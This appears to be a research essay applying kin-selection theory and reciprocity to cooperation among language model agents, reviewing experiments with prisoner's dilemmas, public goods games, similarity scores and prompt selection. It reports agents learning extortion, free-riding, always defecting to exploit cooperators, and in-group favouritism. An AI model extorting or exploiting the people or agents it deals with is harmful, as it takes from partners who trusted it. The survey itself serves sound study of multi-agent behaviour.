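Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. With a score of 80%, a player that learned it was going to cooperate could expect 1.6 points, and one that learned it was going to defect could expect 1. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. The players choose separately, so neither can change what the other does, and defecting earns 1 point more either way. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defection even against an exact copy. The two theories disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem.

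The models' answers contained both arguments. GPT-5.4 mini compared the payoffs for each action its partner might take and, at 100% similarity, concluded that both players would notice that defection was better. Claude gave this argument in some answers and the evidential one in others. It may have returned to defection at the highest scores because describing the partner as an identical reasoner also brings up the textbook argument that two rational players both defect.

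To study the reasoning on a larger scale, the researchers had another language model check the answers for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was important at every score. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an answer, so the shift in the threshold is stronger evidence, but both suggest that these models cooperated because they expected to gain.

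Kin selection does not depend on which decision theory is correct, because a gene for giving can spread whether or not one carrier's act influences another's. The closest parallel in training is a policy gradient that credits an agent with rewards caused by its copy's correlated action. In Kundu's experiment, nobody copied or trained the models according to their points, so their cooperation was not altruism in the sense used here.

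Larger models may respond more strongly to similarity. Kundu and colleagues mainly tested models that were cheap to run. They cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) examined cooperation among learned policies in an earlier study. In its game, as Kundu and colleagues describe it, each player submits a whole policy, for example as code, and both policies receive a number that measures how much they differ. If both policies cooperate only when the difference is small, a player that switches to always defecting makes the difference larger, so its partner defects too. Because defecting now causes a loss, even a player that follows causal decision theory has a reason to cooperate. Players in Kundu and colleagues'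 study could not affect their similarity score in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues assumed a credible signal and left open how to construct one.

### Scores that measure nothing

Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score was calculated from both agents' answers to a particular set of questions, such as moral dilemmas, expert-level exam questions or a survey of career interests. They also urged the models to think hard about how important these questions were for their decision. Yet cooperation hardly depended on which set the researchers named.

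Two of the sets contained no information about the agents, because an outside process flipped coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score was the share of results that matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when this score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%.

People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Burger and colleagues in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday. Animals that rely on a crude sign of kinship can also help the wrong individuals, as herring gulls do when they accept chicks that are not their own. Natural selection tends to remove responses to uninformative cues, because helping non-kin leaves an animal with fewer offspring, but nothing in these tests penalised a model for trusting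 a meaningless score.

Scores from real answers can also mislead, because two agents can agree often without their choices being correlated. Suppose two agents independently choose the first of two options 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of questions, but knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the other's. An evidential reasoner that took 82% as the chance of being copied would cooperate, although the correct value is zero. This error is close to Washburn's fallacy, which is mistaking what individuals have in common for relatedness.

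The models were also poor judges of how similar they were to other models. Kundu and colleagues showed each model another model's answers and reasoning and asked it to score their similarity, without showing it its own answers. Most scores were high, and they depended more on the model doing the judging than on the model being judged. The scores were least accurate for the exam questions, where the models' answers seldom agreed. Scores fell when the models saw only the answers, so familiar-looking reasoning probably made the other models seem more similar.

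The researchers then had the five models play one another with these scores. The table shows the average points per player, where 1 corresponds to mutual defection and 2 to mutual cooperation.

| Questions behind the score | Score from measured agreement | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
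| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

On the exam questions, overestimating their similarity made the players better off on average, because cooperation increases their combined points. But not every player benefits, because GPT-5.4 mini defects at every similarity score. A model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets 0 points, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. Greenbeard cheats benefit from cooperators in the same way.

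Small changes in wording also affected cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude not at all. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a response to the mention of similarity, which could hint at what the experimenter wants.

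### Models told that they are playing themselves

Naming the partner is a simpler way to suggest similarity than giving a score. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, two players each received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split them equally, so a player lost 0.2 points for each point contributed, and the partner gained 0.8. The ratio c/b was therefore one quarter, so an evidential reasoner that believed it was facing itself should have contributed everything.

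Some prompts told the models that they were playing "another AI agent", and others that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false in the first two experiments, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompts also told the models to put the collective first, told them to put themselves first, or gave neither instruction. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the models were told they were playing themselves.

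| Model | Both collective, first experiment | Both collective, second experiment | Both selfish, first experiment | Both selfish, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, the models gave less to their supposed copies when both players had the collective prompt, and more when both had the selfish one. Reasoning about similarity predicts an increase in both cases. Long and Teplica suggest that models with the collective prompt may have become wary of being exploited. These models presumably gave a lot already, so their giving also had more room to fall than to rise. For every model except Llama, gaps of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, before any player could react to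 its partner's behaviour.

The second experiment reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders of who each model's partner was, and no longer asked for reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and several changed direction. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect. Claude's responses sometimes mentioned them, and in one game referred to a seventh reminder that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4.

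In the third experiment, four real copies of a model played together, so the statement that it was playing itself was true. Claude contributed up to 2.5 points more per round with the collective prompt when told this, and Qwen3 did so with the selfish prompt. Llama gave more with the collective prompt but less with the selfish one, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant. Naming the model can clearly affect how much it gives, but a fixed preference for copies of itself does not explain whether it gives more or less.

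Whether a model cooperates may depend more on how its partner reasons than on which model the partner is. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two were the same model.

### Favouring an arbitrary group

Language models also favour partners that share only a group label with them. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied societies of eight agents split into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Every agent in a society ran on the same model, and the labels were random, so an agent was no more similar to its own group than to the other. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of each group and kept a record of what it gave and received. It then made a series of one-off decisions.

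Earlier studies had found that a label alone produced strong favouritism, but in those studies the agents lost nothing by giving. Chen reproduced the favouritism and then let the agents keep points for themselves. For GPT-4.1 mini, the label's effect fell from 6.2 points out of ten to 1.8. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large effect, the median fell from about 6 points to about 2.

Experience had a larger effect once giving left the agent with less. After ten rounds of seeing groups favour their own members, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models showed about 3.5 to 8 points more favouritism. The agents also favoured strangers with their own group's label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. When the invented history showed both groups always splitting points evenly, favouritism almost disappeared. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group,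 all 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models favoured the other group too.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have seen. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions when the history was real, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after an invented history in which each group favoured itself. It had apparently seemed impartial because its copies started with even splits and then followed their own example. The 11 stronger OpenAI models put an individual's record ahead of the group label, giving more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a member of their own group who had been stingy. The four smallest still favoured their group.

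Hamilton's rule cannot explain this giving. The giver lost one point for each point the recipient gained, so b equalled c, and agents were no more related to their own group than to the other. An evidential reasoner would be at best indifferent to such a transfer, even if the recipient were an exact copy. After ten rounds of history, however, agents in most models gave away more than seven of their ten points. The size of the effect depends on wording, and a plainer prompt removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every preference for similar partners as a form of kin selection.

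### Copying the agents that earn the most

If people copy the agents that earn more points, the models or prompts behind those agents become more common. This gives language model agents a form of heredity without any change to their weights. Cooperation based on similarity scores would then be at risk. If everyone received high scores, models that always defect would earn 3 points from every cooperator they met, and users would switch to them. The scores would protect cooperators only if defectors reliably received lower scores.

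*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that such evolution requires little. Twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. They answered arithmetic questions for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model wrote its replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market paid them or how well they had done.

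When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When longer answers cost more money instead, answers became about half as long and accuracy fell to 10%, although nothing in the market rewarded mistakes. Replacing agents at random produced no significant change, so selection caused the fall. The experiment did not measure cooperation, but it suggests that helping could also rise or fall as a side effect of selection for something else, as it could among robots whose genes affected both driving and sharing.

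In 8 of the 10 populations with a penalty on length, all the final agents descended from one founder. This shared ancestry would not favour altruism by itself, because relatedness counts only how much more similar partners are than the population average. That difference stays near zero if partners meet at random.

#### Users who imitate one another

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation by asking three models to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict, and then to turn each strategy into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one. The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, played in random groups, and tended to imitate users with higher payoffs. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations,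 with payoffs as a percentage of the range between the worst and best possible totals.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoffs, groups of 4 | Payoffs, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of collective users by chance. This cannot be the whole explanation, because random grouping in a large population makes relatedness almost zero whatever the group size, and so does not favour unconditional giving in the public goods game. But the game lasted 20 rounds, and many strategies cooperated only if enough other players had. A cooperator can therefore gain by keeping others cooperative,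 and it has much more influence among four players than among 64.

#### The model that gives least

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the whole population instead. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120 units, all players lose their savings with probability p. Five models played against copies of themselves and against each other.

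Four of the models contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which cost them units and helped nobody. These choices look more like a habit than a calculation of costs and benefits. But the standard prompt did not state a goal. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still gave their share at 10% risk.

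Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs to calculate which model would become most common if agents tended to copy others that earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games when selection determined how common each model was, compared with 76% when each model was equally likely. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini, which almost always contributed exactly its share, at moderate and high risk. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3 in both populations.

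Negative relatedness in small populations explains this pattern well. Suppose one agent skips the last payment while its five partners pay their full shares, so the group misses its target by 2 units. The agent that skipped has 22 units at risk, and each of the others has 20. By the earlier condition for spite, skipping can spread if the total harm to others, divided by the number of other agents in the population, exceeds the cost to the agent that skips.

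| Risk | Cost to the agent | Total harm to partners | Harm divided by 5 (population of 6) | Harm divided by 29 (population of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 9 | 50 | 10 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 17.8 | 90 | 18 | 3.10 |

In a population of six, the harm is large enough for skipping to spread at every level of risk, but in a population of 30 this is true only when the risk is 10%. At the two higher risks, skipping should stop spreading once the population reaches seven, and Huynh and colleagues found that the favoured model changed at seven or eight. The agent that skips is worse off than if it had paid, but in a population of six its rivals lose slightly more. An organisation that compares agents only with their teammates and copies the highest earner could therefore select for behaviour that harms the whole team.

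The calculation assumes one agent whose partners always contribute their share, which real models do only approximately. In the full results, the favoured model could also change when the researchers removed one of the five models or weakened selection by making agents less likely to copy higher earners.

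## Cooperation among agents with no relatedness

When agents are unrelated, rb is zero however large b is, so Hamilton's rule never favors help that has a cost to the giver. Unrelated agents can still cooperate if helping now increases what the helper receives later. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers called this reciprocal altruism, although help that repays the helper is not altruism in the sense used here.

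### When the next round covers the cost

Suppose two unrelated agents play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. One of them plays tit-for-tat, which means that it gives in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. If the partner withholds a gift once, it saves c now. In the next round, if there is one, the tit-for-tat player withholds in return, and the partner misses out on b. Giving therefore pays when

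δb > c

The chance of another round, δ, has to exceed c/b, the same threshold as for relatedness. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. If δ is 1/2, a game lasts two rounds on average, and two agents that always give earn 4 each. An agent that never gives earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If δ is 0.2, two agents that always give earn only 2.5 each, while an agent that never gives still earns 3.

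This threshold tells us whether reciprocity can last once it is common, but not how it gets started. A lone tit-for-tat player among agents that never give loses c in every first round and gets nothing back. If a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest never give and partners meet at random, tit-for-tat earns more only when

x > c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c))

The required share of tit-for-tat players is 1/18 of the population when δ = 0.9 and half when δ = 1/2. With a little relatedness, tit-for-tat can spread even when it is rare. If a tit-for-tat player's partner then has the same strategy with probability r, tit-for-tat spreads when r exceeds c(1 − δ)/(b − δc). This threshold is 1/21 when δ = 0.9, whereas the threshold for unconditional giving is 1/3.

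### Learners that adapt to their partners

Gradient training has the same starting problem. Untrained partners do not respond to gifts, so giving lowers an agent's reward by c without changing what its partner does, and agents learn to withhold before any of them has learned to reciprocate. One proposed remedy is to make each agent anticipate how its partner will learn. The best-known method for this, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), updates each agent along the gradient of the reward it would receive after an imagined update by its partner.

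LOLA cannot promote cooperation in a one-off donation game. The partner learns to give less often at a rate that depends only on c and the partner's current policy, so the agent cannot change that rate. The extra terms in the LOLA formula are therefore all zero, and the agent learns to withhold as quickly as an ordinary learner. Bouteiller and colleagues, who use this formula, found that LOLA promoted cooperation in the one-off Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag is worthwhile only if both players do it, but that game is not additive. In the donation game, anticipating a partner's learning helps only if strategies can respond to past moves.

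Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*) studied a repeated game with b = 2 and c = 1, in which each agent maximised only its own reward. They gave some agents a memory that spanned many episodes, so these agents could see their partners learn. Against ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents discovered extortion, a strategy of giving just often enough that the partner does best by always giving. For example, an extorter that gives in five of every seven rounds to a partner that always gives earns 9/7 per round. The partner earns 3/7, which is still more than the 0 it would earn under mutual defection.

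When two extorters met, each pushed the other towards giving, and both ended up cooperating. A group made up only of learning-aware agents never stopped defecting, but a group that also contained ordinary learners did. This was because agents benefited from discovering that they could change an ordinary learner's behaviour, but did not benefit from continuing to extort when they met other extorters.

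A plainer policy gradient failed in the same mixed groups. Ordinary learners update their weights after a batch of games, so one action changes the update only slightly, but that change affects every game in the next batch. The plainer method credited an action only with rewards from its own sequence of games, so it missed most of the action's influence. The full method also worked in a simplified two-player version of Clean Up. Agents trained with it got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning, and when paired with each other, they divided the work more evenly than agents trained by the other methods did.

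Special credit assignment turned out to be unnecessary for cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used the same payoffs and a standard policy-gradient method, and changed only the partners. Each learner spent half its episodes with another learner and half with simple programs that chose their moves using five fixed, randomly drawn probabilities, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the random programs, or told the learners at the start of each episode what kind of partner they had, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection.

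The random programs do not reciprocate on average. Counting only the next round, giving to one of them benefits the giver if it raises the chance of a gift in return by more than c/b, which is one half here. This holds for only one program in eight. A learner therefore has to identify its partner's type during the episode and adapt. Weis and colleagues argue that this adaptation exposes the learner to extortion, and that mutual extortion again turns into cooperation.

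Each step in this explanation was tested separately, mainly with a second algorithm that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. An agent trained only against random programs learned to adapt to each one. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it, and two such extorters then moved towards cooperation. With the standard policy gradient, this last step was unstable, and some pairs fell back into defection. The evidence that agents learn to cooperate is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why they do, at least for the standard method.

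Each learner in these experiments had its own weights and its own reward. Neither relatedness nor a reward weight can explain why they cooperated.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models can adapt to a partner without any training in the game. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that earlier models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Testing for a threshold is more demanding, because the models should stop cooperating when another round becomes too unlikely.

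Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. In one experiment, cooperating gave the partner 10 points and cost the cooperator between 0 and 10. As the cost rose, most of the models cooperated less. GPT-5 came close to always defecting, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same forgiving strategy at every cost below 10. The prompt said only that there would be "several rounds", so the results can't be checked against a predicted threshold for cooperation.

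In another experiment, Pal and colleagues set the chance of stopping after each round at 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude and Llama 3.3 did not change their behavior in response to this chance. With the payoffs used, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain mutual cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one half, as it was in all four settings. The lack of response therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure to reason about the future.

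The tournaments in Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, crossed the threshold. Two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies played repeated games with the same payoffs, and high scorers gained copies over five phases. Each of the 24 agents met every other agent once, so relatedness was −1/23.

| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
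|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

At 75%, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, and the final population consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Each tournament ran only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the direction of the result agrees with the theory. The theory can hold for different reasons. Gemini changed its behaviour when cooperation was no longer advantageous, whereas selection removed GPT-4o mini because it did not adapt.

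Selection does not always produce cooperation, even where it would benefit the agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), new agents received the strategies of the best-scoring half of the previous generation in their prompts. The agents' final resources rose reliably over the generations when they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not when they ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

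The models also respond to factors that don't appear in any threshold for cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much models cooperated, although it should make no difference. Playing in Vietnamese instead of English also changed how much they cooperated. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that three older models cooperated more with partners whose pictures showed cooperative facial expressions. All three responded more to whether the partner's strategy was generous or extortionate.

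### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Repeated play is one of several arrangements that can make cooperation advantageous for unrelated agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three others in four games, played by six language models that were told to maximise their own points. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1.

With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. For example, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then never lowers a player's score, and raises it by one point when the other player also delegates. Contracts let players transfer points to each other for particular actions. If each promises the other 1.5 points for cooperating, a player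 gains 0.5 points by cooperating, whatever the partner does. The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used the replicator equation to calculate what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more.

| Arrangement | Payoff with equal shares of each model | Payoff after selection |
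|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection with zero relatedness reduced the little cooperation there was in the unmodified games, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When games were repeated, or when agents could use mediation or contracts, selection raised payoffs almost to those of full cooperation. In all three settings, an agent could lose by defecting, and models that kept defecting or failed to use the arrangement became less common relative to those that cooperated.

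Reputation worked poorly, although the theory allows full cooperation there too. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more under reputation when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Under repetition, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made no difference. This is consistent with δb > c but does not test it, because all the tested values are above the prisoner's dilemma threshold of one half.

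### Free-riding and differences between developers

Some models withhold help that others give under identical rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game without giving them a goal. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool that grew by 60% and was split equally. The agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

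Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Contributions were five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview. But the average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the researchers increased its reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not always reduce giving.

Fear of punishment probably does not explain the conventional models' generosity, because they mostly rewarded other agents rather than punishing them. Punishment could still have outweighed the gain from free-riding. If all seven agents join the group, one that keeps all its tokens saves 15.4, while six punishments of 3 tokens each would take away 18. Reasoning does not fully explain free-riding either, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also almost always defected in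 one-off games.

The largest comparison, Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers 25 models. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso identifies the developer as the best predictor of cooperation. Anthropic's four larger models all fell between 69% and 71.5%, but OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so it is hard to predict how much a model from either of those two companies will cooperate without knowing the version.

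The models also differed in the tenth and final round, when no one could repay a gift later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. The payoffs, relatedness and number of rounds were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference. It must come from how the companies trained the models, which did not involve the points in this game.

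### Assistants that help unrelated people

The most familiar example of a machine helping others is an assistant that answers people's questions. People and assistants have no ancestry or network in common, so their relatedness is zero, and most users will never help the assistant in return.

Developers train assistants partly by rewarding answers that people, or models that imitate their judgement, rate highly. Suppose a helpful answer gets a rating of 0.8 but loses 0.1 for its extra length, while a refusal gets 0.3. Helping then raises the reward by 0.4, so c is −0.4 and rb > c holds even with r = 0. This help is not altruism, however much the user gains. Similarly, a dairy cow gives milk to unrelated humans, but giving more milk leaves her with more descendants because breeders choose daughters of the cows that give most.

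An answer uses the company's computing power and the user's time, but neither counts toward c unless the reward includes it. An observer who added up the resources an assistant uses to help strangers could therefore wrongly conclude that it violates Hamilton's rule.

Training makes help rarer when it lowers the reward, however useful the help is. For example, if raters mark an answer down by 0.2 when it corrects a user's mistake, c is 0.2, and the user's benefit does not enter the update. Such help could still survive in a finished assistant if training seldom included situations that call for it, or if the weights that produce it also produce help that raters like. Occasional help of this kind is therefore not evidence against the rule, which concerns how training with that penalty would change the behaviour.

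### Returned help as a form of assortment

Defenders of a general rule argue that it covers all these cases. In 1985 David Queller proposed replacing relatedness with a measure of how an individual's genes correlate with the behaviour of its partners. Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli argued more broadly in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) that helping spreads when those who carry the trait for it receive enough help from others, whether or not the others carry it too. Reciprocity can achieve this among unrelated agents, because tit-for-tat players give more help to agents that help them.

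The argument is correct for the repeated donation game. Again let a share x of the population play tit-for-tat while the rest never give, with partners chosen at random. If n is the average number of rounds, a tit-for-tat player receives x(n − 1) more gifts per game than an agent that never gives, and makes x(n − 1) + 1 more. The measure that replaces relatedness is the ratio of the two:

A = x(n − 1) / (x(n − 1) + 1)

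With b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average, it takes these values:

| Share playing tit-for-tat | A | Ab − c | Does tit-for-tat spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | −0.75 | No |
| 5% | 0.31 | −0.07 | No |
| 10% | 0.47 | +0.42 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.82 | +1.45 | Yes |
| Nearly 100% | 0.90 | +1.70 | Yes |

The sign changes at a share of 1/18, as it did when we compared payoffs directly. When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, A equals δ, and Ab > c becomes the condition for reciprocity to last. In that condition, δ replaces relatedness because it measures how reliably help is returned.

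Others leave r at zero and count returned gifts as a direct benefit to the giver. When nearly everyone reciprocates, a gift costs 1 and brings back 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so c is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. The condition 0 > −1.7 holds by the same margin as in the last row of the table. Contracts fit this description best because they change the cost of cooperating, while mediators fit the first because they match the actions of the agents who delegate to them. Either description is valid, but using both at once would count the returned gifts twice.

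### Can the reply predict anything?

The table is a prediction because it uses only the strategies, their shares and the length of the game. But comparing payoffs gave the same threshold without using assortment, so the general rule adds an interpretation here, not a new result. If a researcher instead measures A after the agents have played, or moves returned help from one side of the inequality to the other until the inequality fits, the bookkeeping objection applies.

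The experiment by Weis and colleagues is a harder case because the agents learned their strategies. The payoffs and the length of the game were the same with and without the random programs. On average, a random program is no more likely to give after receiving a gift than after receiving none, so including these programs adds no assortment at the outset. Someone who calculated A before training would have had no reason to expect the programs to matter, yet they determined whether the agents cooperated or defected. Measuring A after training could still have described the cooperative outcome accurately.

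The reply keeps some predictive power where help cannot be returned. In the last round of a game with a known end, a gift to a stranger brings no later benefit, and if both players choose independently given what they have seen, there is no assortment between their gifts in that round either. Under every version of the rule, selection or training on the players' own points should then remove the gift. The calculated decline in CoopEval's unmodified games is consistent with this. A direct test would be to train a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which gives in more than half of its last rounds, on its own points in games of known length. If last-round giving persisted through long training that regularly sampled both actions, something other than the payoffs, such as correlated choices or a hidden reward for giving, would have to be sustaining it.
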